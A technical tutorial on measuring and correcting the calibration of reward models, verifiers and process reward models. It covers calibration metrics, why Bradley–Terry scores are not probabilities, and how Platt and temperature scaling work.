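# Recalibrating reward models and verifiers after training: Platt scaling, temperature scaling and quantile regression

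## What reward models and verifiers output, and what calibration means

A reward model is trained to score a language model's output by how good it is or how much people would prefer it. A verifier is trained to score whether an output is correct. Developers use both kinds of model to train language models and to choose one answer out of several. Choosing an answer requires only the order of the scores, but other uses depend on their actual values. For example, a program that stops sampling once a verifier gives an answer a 95% chance of being correct works only if that probability is accurate.

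The scores from reward models and verifiers often rank good outputs above bad ones but are inaccurate as probabilities. To correct them after training, an engineer fits a function, called the recalibration map, that converts each raw score into a probability. The engineer fits it on held-out data, which are labelled outputs that were not used to train the scorer. A small dataset can be enough. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted a map with two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. Before fitting the map, the engineer needs to know what kind of number the scorer outputs and which event the probability should describe.

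### What the scorers emit

A preference reward model emits one unbounded number per answer. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, a language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a score $r$. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the observed preferences,

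$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing in training, so a score of 3.2 on its own has no fixed meaning.

The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, the logarithm of the odds: $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, 0.99 has 4.6, and 0.1 has −2.2. The simplest recalibration maps work on logits because the sigmoid still returns a valid probability after any stretch or shift.

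An outcome verifier scores a finished answer for correctness by outputting a probability, or values that can be combined into one. In one design, a small layer on top of a language model outputs a logit, and the verifier is trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Lambert notes that many such verifiers output a logit at every token, which the user has to combine, for instance by taking the mean, minimum or product of the probabilities. This choice strongly affects calibration. The mean of 200 probabilities of 0.99 is 0.99, while their product is about 0.13.

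Another design, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, proposed, treats verification as ordinary next-token prediction. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a verifier of this type for software repairs. It reads a whole attempt at a repair and then predicts YES or NO. With $l_y$ and $l_n$ for the log-probabilities of those two tokens, the score is

$$\frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y}+e^{l_n}} = \sigma(l_y - l_n),$$

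so a verifier with two logits is really a verifier with one, namely their difference.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a partial solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) inserts a special marker after every step and applies the same Yes/No formula at each marker. Each score depends only on the problem and the steps up to that marker. Other PRMs classify each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

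A general language model can also act as a judge, with only a prompt and no special training. If the prompt asks for a grade, the grades can be very coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100. The grades took only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers to the same prompt were ties.

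Token probabilities, where the interface exposes them, give a finer score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability of each number token, instead of taking the most likely grade. For a yes-or-no verdict, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the total probability of all tokens that spell YES by the total for YES and NO, which preserves information that a single sampled verdict would lose. Neither method ensures a calibrated probability, so a weighted grade of 73 can't be read as a 73% probability without checking such grades against outcomes.

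### Which event the probability describes

The score $Z$ is read as the probability that the outcome $Y$ is positive ($Y = 1$) rather than negative ($Y = 0$). In the notation of *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), the scorer is calibrated if $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = Z$, so, for example, 80% of all cases with a score of 0.8 turn out positive. The condition applies to groups of cases with the same score, not to individual cases, and it doesn't define what counts as positive.

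For an outcome verifier, positive means that the finished answer is correct. An answer to a mathematics problem is already right or wrong when the verifier reads it, so a score of 0.8 reflects the verifier's limited ability to tell which. The score is accurate if about four in five answers that receive it are correct.

For a preference reward model, the positive outcome is that people prefer answer A to answer B, so the probability to check is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, not either score alone. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for such pairs and for longer rankings, and proves that a model can be calibrated on pairs but not on longer rankings. In its example, all six orderings of three items are equally likely. A model assigns probability 1/3 to each of two opposite orderings, one of which puts item 1 first, and 1/12 to each of the other four.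 Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, which is correct, but the model's probability that item 1 is the best of the three is 5/12 instead of 1/3. Anyone who wants the probability that an answer is the best of several has to check that probability directly.

For a PRM, positive usually means that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. The success probability of a partial solution is the chance that a given policy (the language model that writes the solutions) reaches a correct answer when it continues from there. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) includes the policy in the definition, and its measurements show why. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the small model Llama-3.2-1B was right in 23% of single attempts and Qwen-2.5-7B in 80%. Those figures are the average success probabilities before either model has written a step.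 A PRM that sees only the problem gives it the same score whichever model solves it, so its average score must miss at least one of the two figures by 28 percentage points or more. A PRM can therefore be calibrated for one policy and badly miscalibrated for another. Changing how the same policy samples its answers can have a similar effect.

The policy in the definition can differ from the one that writes the solution. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for measuring a step's progress under a separate "prover" policy, in which case the score describes the prover's chances of success.

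Nobody can observe a success probability directly, so the standard approach is to estimate it from rollouts. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a partial solution to its final answer. If $K$ of $N$ rollouts end correctly, the estimate is $K/N$. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for a fixed answering policy. Any single estimate is still noisy, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the true probability. Li and colleagues used 16 rollouts for each label in their training set, which gives a standard error of 0.125 when the true probability is 0.5.

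Some datasets replace the fraction with a hard label that is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, which changes the target. With eight rollouts, a partial solution with a success probability of 0.2 gets a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time ($1 - 0.8^8$).

Another view is that a PRM should predict whether the latest step is correct. This can differ from whether the policy goes on to solve the problem, because a policy can notice a wrong step and recover, or follow a correct step with a blunder. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from rollouts with human judgments of the same steps. The two agreed in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on which of seven models produced the rollouts. Xie and colleagues treat the disagreement as label noise because they want to predict step correctness, which shouldn't depend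 on which model continues the solution. For someone who wants to know how likely a particular policy is to solve the problem, the label should depend on the policy, so the fraction of successful rollouts is the right one. The same PRM score can therefore be well calibrated as a prediction of step correctness and poorly calibrated as a prediction of the policy's success, or the reverse.

### Measuring the error

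Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability for case $i$, $y_i$ the outcome, and $n$ the number of cases. Two standard measures compare each prediction with its own outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A prediction of 0.999 for a wrong answer adds about 1 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log-loss sum.

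Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probability gets the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the true probability is $q$ and the prediction is $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$. The second does not depend on $p$, so even a perfectly calibrated scorer usually has a Brier score above zero. If the target is a rollout fraction $K/N$ instead of a single outcome, the second term shrinks to $q(1-q)/N$. Brier scores against rollout fractions are therefore not comparable with those against right-or-wrong labels.

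The positive Brier score averages $\max(p_i - y_i, 0)^2$, so it counts only overestimates. Park and colleagues use it to show the direction of the error. When one widely used PRM scored solutions by Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, its Brier score was 0.241 and its positive Brier score was 0.223, so overestimation accounted for more than 90% of the squared error.

The remaining measures sort predictions into bins. For each bin $b$ with $n_b$ cases, compute the average prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gaps by bin size, and the average calibration error (ACE) gives each of the $B$ non-empty bins equal weight:

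$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|, \qquad \text{ACE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b |\bar p_b - \bar y_b|.$$

Take ten scored answers, five of them correct, and five bins of width 0.2:

| Bin | Scores (✓ correct, ✗ wrong) | Average score | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.10 ✗ | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.25 ✗, 0.35 ✓ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | none | – | – | – |
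| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65 ✓, 0.75 ✗ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.82 ✗, 0.88 ✓, 0.90 ✗, 0.94 ✓, 0.96 ✓ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the fraction correct against the average score, with one point per bin. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points at 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90 lie below it, which indicates overconfidence, and the point at 0.30 lies above it. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.24. The ACE, the unweighted average of the four gaps, is 0.20. It is lower than the ECE because the bin with the most samples has the largest gap.

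In real data, ECE can instead be lower than ACE. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, Park and colleagues found an ECE of 0.24 and an ACE of 0.49 for the same PRM and the same small Llama model. Most partial solutions fell in bins with modest gaps, but some bins with few solutions had large gaps.

ECE is the most common of these numbers and probably the least trustworthy, partly because it depends on the bins. For the ten answers above, it is 0.16 with one bin, 0.22 with two, 0.24 with five and 0.36 with ten. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the predictions are 0.35, half are 0.65 and the observed frequency is 0.5. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.15. Narrow bins hold few cases, so chance alone creates gaps between predictions and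 observed frequencies, and the ECE of a model with fixed calibration tends to fall as the test set grows, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Replacing the bins would not fully solve the problem, because no method can estimate the squared version of the error consistently without some assumption about the data, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

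### Calibration and ranking are separate

Many uses of a scorer depend only on how it ranks answers. In best-of-N, the policy samples N answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which answer is kept, so a scorer can be excellent at best-of-N even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table above, the correct answer scores higher in 18 of the 25 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.72.

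Two more scorers rate the same ten answers. Scorer R assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.90 to every wrong one. Scorer C assigns every answer 0.5, the base rate.

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE (five bins) | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer in the table above | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.268 | 0.75 |
| R: perfect order, inflated scores | 1.00 | 0.445 | 0.405 | 1.16 |
| C: always the base rate | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

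Scorer C has an ECE of zero because all its scores fall in one bin, where their average matches the fraction of correct answers. Yet its scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. *JUCAL* (2026) attributes this to ECE not being a proper scoring rule, so a model that ignores its input can still reach zero.

The Brier score and log loss also rank C above R. Both penalize poor calibration and missing information together, and the penalty for R's inflated scores is larger than the penalty for C's lack of information. Recalibration reverses this ranking. A map that sends 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 reduces R's Brier score to zero, while C's stays at 0.25 because no function of a constant score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparisons between scorers are therefore fairer when each is first recalibrated on the same held-out data. Agnihotri and Kapoor follow this protocol.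 They give every method the same calibration labels, compare methods by Brier score and log loss, and report ECE only for information.

In real verifiers, too, ranking quality can stay nearly the same while calibration varies widely. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their software verifier on five different mixtures of successful and failed attempts. Each version then chose among 32 attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max on every task. The chosen attempts solved between 69.4% and 71.8% of the tasks, and AUROC stayed between 0.734 and 0.755, but ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541. The version whose choices solved the most tasks had an ECE of 0.299, more than twice that of the best-calibrated version. Across unrelated reward models, however, Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate on the benchmark RewardBench 2, though the correlation was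 imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, so it can hide a difference at the one cut-off a user may care about. Gulati and Wunder compared a judge's YES probability with a score they computed from the judge's internal activations. For one model on grade-school mathematics, neither score was clearly better by AUROC. But checking only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with the activation-based score than with the YES probability.

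Pooling answers from different questions can also make a scorer look better than it is, because a high score for every answer to an easy question counts as good ranking. That doesn't help best-of-N, which chooses among answers to the same question. In Landesberg's test with 5,000 prompts and four candidate answers each, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-graded answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

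## Why raw scores are not probabilities

Some miscalibration comes from limited training data and would shrink with more data. The rest comes from the training objective, because a scorer can meet its objective perfectly and still output numbers that differ from the probabilities a user wants. Preference reward models and process reward models (PRMs) have different objectives, so their scores are miscalibrated in different ways.

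### Each prompt has its own free offset

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The usual training set only compares answers to the same prompt, so the data don't determine $c(x)$.

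Suppose one model scores two answers to an easy question at 4 and 2, and two answers to a hard question at 1 and −1. A second model scores the easy question's answers at 0 and −2, and the hard question's at 7 and 5. The two models have identical losses, although the first gives higher scores to the easy question's answers and the second gives higher scores to the hard question's.

The offset remains even in an ideal reward model. Developers sometimes train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, which Lambert still counts as Bradley–Terry training. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that two answers are correct, and suppose that these two events are independent. If exactly one answer is correct, the chance that it is A is

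$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)} = \sigma\big(\text{logit}\,p_A-\text{logit}\,p_B\big).$$

The ideal score is therefore $\text{logit}\,p + c(x)$, the log-odds of correctness plus an unknown number. A gap of 2.2 between two scores is equally consistent with probabilities of correctness of 0.9 and 0.5 or of 0.5 and 0.1. Applying the sigmoid to a single score gives only the predicted probability of beating an answer that scores 0, and the training data don't determine how good such an answer would be.

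In practice a single network scores all prompts, so similar prompts probably get similar offsets. But those offsets come from the network's architecture and initial weights, not from any comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about domains. If people compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

Tests that rank answers to the same prompt can't detect score offsets that differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models on selection across prompts, subtracted a separate offset from the scores for each of 378 prompts and confirmed that the ranking of answers within each prompt stayed the same.

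Comparisons between answers to different prompts would help determine the offsets, because the difference $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$ then enters the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt. Its own reason for recommending cross-prompt pairs is that the two answers differ more in quality on average, which improves the labels.

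A more common approach is to add a penalty that pulls scores toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods that add uncertainty estimates to reward scores, penalizes $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$. Some of these methods train several scorers and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty, so different offsets would inflate the estimate even if the scorers ranked every answer alike. The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the average score of every pair toward zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. The resulting offset is only a convention, so the scores still don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms.

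A recalibration map that receives only the score can't remove these offsets either. If two answers to different prompts both score 3, the map gives them the same probability, even if one is far more likely to be correct.

### Training makes the gaps too large

The gaps between scores are meaningful because Bradley–Terry training fits them to observed preferences, but training can make them far too large. For a correctly ranked pair with gap $\Delta$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores therefore lowers the loss on every pair, and no finite scale minimizes the loss.

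Data is separable when some model can rank every pair correctly. A large network can come close to this on preference data, especially if each pair has only one label. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and the only person asked chose A. The right gap between their scores is about 0.4, the log-odds of 0.6, but an infinite gap best fits the single label. *ResponseRank* gives the classical condition for recovering the scores of a fixed set of items, up to a shared constant. The graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Two answers compared only once don't satisfy this condition.

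A small calculation shows the effect on new data. Suppose a model ranks all its training pairs correctly but only 80% of held-out pairs, and the gap between the two scores is the same size in every pair.

| Gap | Predicted probability | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.20 |

The ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is 80% in every row. Only the confidence changes, and the training loss is lowest in the row with the worst calibration. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves more generally that the fitted scores converge to the true ones with unlimited comparisons, but that fully minimizing the loss on a finite sample can lead to a large loss on the population.

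Lambert reports that most developers train a reward model for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, the usual precaution. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) supports this practice. It trained for three epochs to study memorization, and validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch and substantially worse in longer runs. On one of the datasets, the training loss also dropped sharply after each epoch, as expected if the model had memorized pairs. Since accuracy fell too, the extra training damaged the ranking of responses as well as the scale of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between scores afterwards would have repaired only part of the harm.

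Another option is to change the loss so that a finite gap minimizes it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, and adds a penalty that grows as the predicted probability approaches 1. Even without such a penalty, inflated gaps are easier to repair after training than free offsets, because dividing by one number corrects the gaps if they are all too large by the same factor.

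### A likely winner need not be a likely outcome

Even with unlimited data and gaps of the right size, a Bradley–Terry probability is the probability that one option wins a comparison, and a user may want the probability of something else. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the two differ greatly. It uses a language model rather than a reward model. Given a description of a robot about to push a cube, the model assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes. For the training comparisons, a simulated judge that knew the actual outcome chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it.

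An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons if the winner is whichever option is closer to the actual result. For example, suppose a cube stops at the left end of a track half the time and at the right end the other half, but never in the middle. "Middle" beats "right" when the cube stops on the left and loses when it stops on the right, so it wins half of these comparisons. The same holds for "middle" against "left", and the two ends also split their comparisons equally. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives each position a probability of 1/3, although the true probability of "middle" is zero.

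Before Bradley–Terry training, the model's estimates of the probability of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on unseen layouts. The training then moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 simulated versions of the situation. Shi and colleagues had predicted this result before training by calculating the optimum of the loss. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. The comparisons therefore contained enough information, and the Bradley–Terry loss caused the shift.

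The experiment covers one simulated task, one small model and one judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. After the shift, a rule that rejected any push above a fixed predicted accident probability turned down too many safe ones. Choosing a new threshold using true outcomes recovered the lost performance, which is encouraging for recalibration.

### A PRM learns the success rate of the policy behind its labels

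A process reward model (PRM) trained on rollouts has no free offset, because its target is an absolute number. It is usually trained with log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a perfectly trained PRM would output the correct probability of success, but only for the policy that generated the rollouts.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. Let $r$ be the PRM's output, $\pi_1$ the policy that produced the training labels, $\pi_2$ the policy whose solutions the PRM now scores, and $q^{\pi}$ the success probability of policy $\pi$ from a given partial solution. Then

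$$r-q^{\pi_2}=\underbrace{(r-q^{\pi_1})}_{\text{error under the labelling policy}}+\underbrace{(q^{\pi_1}-q^{\pi_2})}_{\text{difference between the policies}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for every PRM and every partial solution. If the labelling policy would succeed 80% of the time, a weaker policy would succeed 40% of the time, and the PRM outputs 0.75, the total error for the weaker policy is +0.35. The PRM's own error contributes −0.05 and the difference between the policies contributes +0.40. More training data of the same kind can shrink only the PRM's own error. The difference between the policies is positive when the new policy is weaker and negative when it is stronger.

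To observe the first term alone, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM based on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text, on a dataset of labelled steps from visual reasoning problems. They tested it against labels from the same dataset, so the policy didn't change. On held-out problems from a source in the training data, the errors were spread around zero. On Geometry3K, a source excluded from training, the errors were substantially larger.

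They then used a weaker policy, InternVL2.5-2B, to produce 16 rollouts from each partial solution, and another language model compared the final answers with the known ones. The PRM's scores were now too high on average on UniGeo, one of the training sources, and even more so on MathVision, which was not a training source. This agrees with the overestimation that Park and colleagues measured for text-only PRMs.

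The UniGeo result is clearer evidence for a policy effect than the MathVision result. On MathVision, the problems were new to the PRM and the weaker policy had written the partial solutions, so both terms of the decomposition could contribute. Each estimate is noisy with 16 rollouts, but the noise averages to zero, so it can't produce a consistent bias. Attributing all of the UniGeo bias to the policy still assumes that the PRM's errors on UniGeo would have averaged zero under the original policy, as they did on the other familiar source.

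The second term also varies between partial solutions. A weak policy may succeed almost as often as a strong one when only the final answer remains to be written down, but it can succeed much less often at the start of a hard problem. Subtracting one fixed amount from every score would therefore correct some scores too much and others too little.

### How well calibrated preference reward models are

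Two recent studies directly measured the calibration of preference reward models. Thies and colleagues tested every Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. This benchmark presents four answers to each prompt, and they chose the five categories in which exactly one answer is right. They used the four scores to compute each answer's probability of being the best, pooled these probabilities over all prompts and answers, and calculated the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

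Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in those categories, whereas in mathematics or precise instruction following, one small error can ruin an answer, which makes a model's confidence less informative.

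Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Take a model that always puts nearly all its probability on one of the four answers and is right for a fraction $a$ of prompts. Its ECE is $(1-a)/2$, which is 0.05 at 90% accuracy and 0.20 at 60%. Among very overconfident models, greater accuracy lowers the ECE even if the models' probabilities are no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

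The paper's formula divides each score by the sum of the four scores, which is correct if the scores are positive strengths. The usual unbounded reward scores are logarithms of strengths, so they need to be exponentiated first. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, exponentiating gives the first answer a probability of 0.71, while dividing the raw scores gives 0.50. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the 0.71 unchanged but lowers the 0.50 to 0.28. If the paper's ECEs were calculated with the printed formula and without exponentiating, they depend partly on arbitrary offsets in the scores.

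*RewardUQ* instead trained its own reward models and measured pairwise probabilities on the original RewardBench. It counted each pair twice, once in each order. Otherwise the preferred answer could always come first, and the observed frequency would be 1 in every bin. With both orders included, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero.

All four uncertainty methods had an ECE below 0.1 for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 preference pairs. These conditions were favorable because every model trained for a single epoch and the search for training settings capped ECE on validation data at 0.05. Reward models selected only for accuracy could be considerably worse calibrated.

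Another reason for the smaller models' low ECE is that their predictions clustered around 0.5. Their confident predictions were slightly overconfident. Gains on the study's main score, which rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident wrong ones, diminished as model size increased. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in the larger models.

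## Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, fitted to held-out data, which corrects gaps between scores that training has inflated by a common factor. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a fitted constant after the rescaling. For preference pairs, this constant usually has to be zero, which makes the two methods the same. The constant can matter more than the division when the scores are used to predict whether an answer is correct.

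### Platt's method

Platt scaling comes from work on support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier. An SVM gives each example an unbounded number and predicts the class from its sign. A larger number puts the example further from the boundary between the classes, but, as with a raw reward score, nothing ties it to a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, left the trained SVM alone and put its output $s$ through a sigmoid:

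$$p = \sigma(a s + b).$$

The slope $a$ sets how quickly the probability rises with the score, and $-b/a$ is the score at which the probability is 0.5.

The first step is to find labelled examples whose scores the classifier's training hasn't distorted. SVM training pushes many training examples to a score of exactly 1 or −1, but the scores of new examples won't cluster at those values. One of Platt's remedies was to keep 30% of the data out of the SVM's training and fit the sigmoid on that part.

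The second step is to choose $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the log loss

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_i \big[t_i \log p_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

For now, let the target $t_i$ be the label itself, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The derivatives are simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_i s_i\,(p_i - t_i).$$

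Both are zero at the minimum. The first condition makes the fitted Platt map's average predicted probability equal the average target on the data used for the fit. The second condition means the errors on that data have no linear trend with the score.

Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that this loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. A short way to see it is to move from any point $(a,b)$ in any direction $(u,v)$. The second derivative along the way is

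$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(u s_i + v)^2,$$

which is never negative. It is zero only if $u s_i + v = 0$ for every example, and that requires all the scores to be equal. With at least two different scores, the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum.

There may be no minimum at all if the targets are plain labels. Suppose that five correct answers all score 1 and five wrong ones all score −1. As in Bradley–Terry training on separable data, a steeper slope then always lowers the loss. Platt's third ingredient prevents this by replacing the labels with slightly softer targets. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples,

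$$t_i = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}\ \text{ for positives}, \qquad t_i = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}\ \text{ for negatives}.$$

The first fraction is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next case is a success after $N_+$ successes in a row, assuming a uniform prior over the unknown success rate. In the example, the targets are 6/7 and 1/7, so the fit converges to $a = \log 6 \approx 1.79$ and $b = 0$, and the fitted probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14. With 500 examples in each class, the targets are 0.998 and 0.002, and the smoothing hardly matters unless the classes are separable.

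Platt's published pseudocode for minimizing the convex, two-parameter loss contained mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that it computed the loss with the last example's target in place of each example's own. It also evaluated $\log(1-p)$ directly, which fails when a computer rounds $1-p$ to zero, as it does for a log-odds of 64. Even with the first mistake corrected, the code averaged 589 overflow errors over 110 settings on one of two test datasets, and it sometimes stopped short of the minimum. Numerical errors like these can be avoided by setting $z = as+b$ and computing each example's loss as $\log(1+e^{z}) - tz$ when $z$ is negative and as $\log(1+e^{-z}) + (1-t)z$ otherwise. The same formulas are useful in hand-written code that fits a map to large verifier logits.

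### When the sigmoid is the right shape

Let $\pi$ be the fraction of answers that are correct, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the score among correct and wrong answers. Bayes' rule in log-odds form is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}\mid s) = \text{logit}\,\pi + \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

Platt scaling is exact when the last term is a straight line in $s$. Normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same variance $v$ satisfy this, because the $s^2$ terms cancel:

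$$\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = \frac{(s-\mu_0)^2-(s-\mu_1)^2}{2v} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}\,s - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2v}.$$

The two parameters are therefore

$$a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}, \qquad b = \text{logit}\,\pi - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2v}.$$

If a reward model's scores average 3 on correct answers and 1 on wrong ones, with variance 2 in each class, then $a = 1$ and $b = \text{logit}\,\pi - 2$. A score of 4 then means a 0.88 probability of being correct if half of all answers are correct, but 0.65 if only a fifth are. The base rate affects only $b$, so a map fitted on easy problems will overestimate the probability of correctness on hard ones even if the two score distributions don't change.

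The formula for $a$ also applies to the inflated scores from the previous section. Multiplying every score by $k$ multiplies the difference between the means by $k$ and the variance by $k^2$, so the slope falls to $a/k$, which exactly cancels the inflation.

Platt chose the sigmoid for a different reason. The SVM scores he looked at were far from normal, and the class densities looked exponential where the classes overlapped. If $f_1$ rises like $e^{c_1 s}$ there and $f_0$ falls like $e^{-c_0 s}$, the log ratio is $(c_0+c_1)s$ plus a constant, which is again linear in $s$.

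The sigmoid form no longer holds if the two normal distributions have unequal variances, because the log-odds then contain the term $\tfrac12(1/v_0 - 1/v_1)\,s^2$. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that their scores have mean 2 and variance 1, and that the scores of wrong answers have mean 0 and variance 4. The probability of being correct peaks at about 0.80 near a score of 2.7 and falls to 0.34 at a score of 5, because scores that high come mostly from wrong answers, which have the larger variance. Platt criticized an earlier proposal to fit a separate variance for each class because of this loss of monotonicity. A sigmoid can't reproduce the downturn, but it is debatable whether it should, since the downturn depends on the tails of the fitted distributions, where there is the least data.

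### Probabilities should enter as log-odds

Many verifiers output a probability $q$ instead of an unbounded score. An engineer can use $q$ directly in the formula, as $\sigma(aq+b)$, but no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves a calibrated verifier's probabilities unchanged. The closest match near $q = 0.5$ is $a = 4$ and $b = -2$, which gives the correct value and slope there, but it turns 0.9 into 0.83 and never returns anything above 0.88.

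Taking the logit first removes the problem:

$$p = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}\,q + b\big), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{a}.$$

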